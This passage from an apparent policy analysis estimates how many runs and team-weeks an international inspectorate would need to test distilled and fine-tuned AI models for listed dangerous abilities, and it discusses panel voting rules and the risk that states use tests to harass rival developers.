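Suppose the inspectorate receives 1,000 notices a year about distilled and fine-tuned models. Ten of these models have the listed ability, 90 are weaker and succeed in 5% of attempts, and 900 never succeed. About 40% of the weaker models will succeed at least once by luck in the short test's ten runs, so roughly 46 models will go on to the full test.

| | Short test first | Full test for all 1,000 |
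|---|---|---|
| Runs | About 14,600 | 100,000 |
| Testers' time, at two weeks per full test | 92 team-weeks | 2,000 team-weeks |

With the short test, two teams could do the full tests in a year, while testing everything fully would take almost 40 teams. The short tests also need staff, and these figures cover only one ability. An annex with separate entries for hacking, biology and AI research would need three sets of tests and specialists. There could also be far more than 1,000 notices, since developers publish thousands of adapted versions of popular open models. The inspectorate might have to limit the duty to models offered to the public or to large customers, which would miss some models made for private use.

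The entry also leaves people to judge how many of another model's answers make a new model "distilled", how hard testers should try before they clear a model, and when a suspicion justifies a test. In the EU, the Commission makes decisions like these, and developers can challenge them in court. An international inspectorate would have staff from countries whose companies compete with each other. If it investigated a developer, that developer's government would suspect the other countries of trying to delay the developer's product or learn its secrets.

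Drafters could reduce that suspicion by giving the panel power only to order a test and basing the listing on the published pass mark. An unnecessary test would delay a developer by a few weeks, whereas a refusal to test could leave a dangerous model in use. That is a reason to require fewer votes than the EU's simple majority of all panel members. But if a third of a 60-member panel, or 20 experts, could order a test, a group of allied countries with 20 seats could use tests to harass a rival's developers. Limiting how often the panel may test the same company without finding a listed ability would make that harder.
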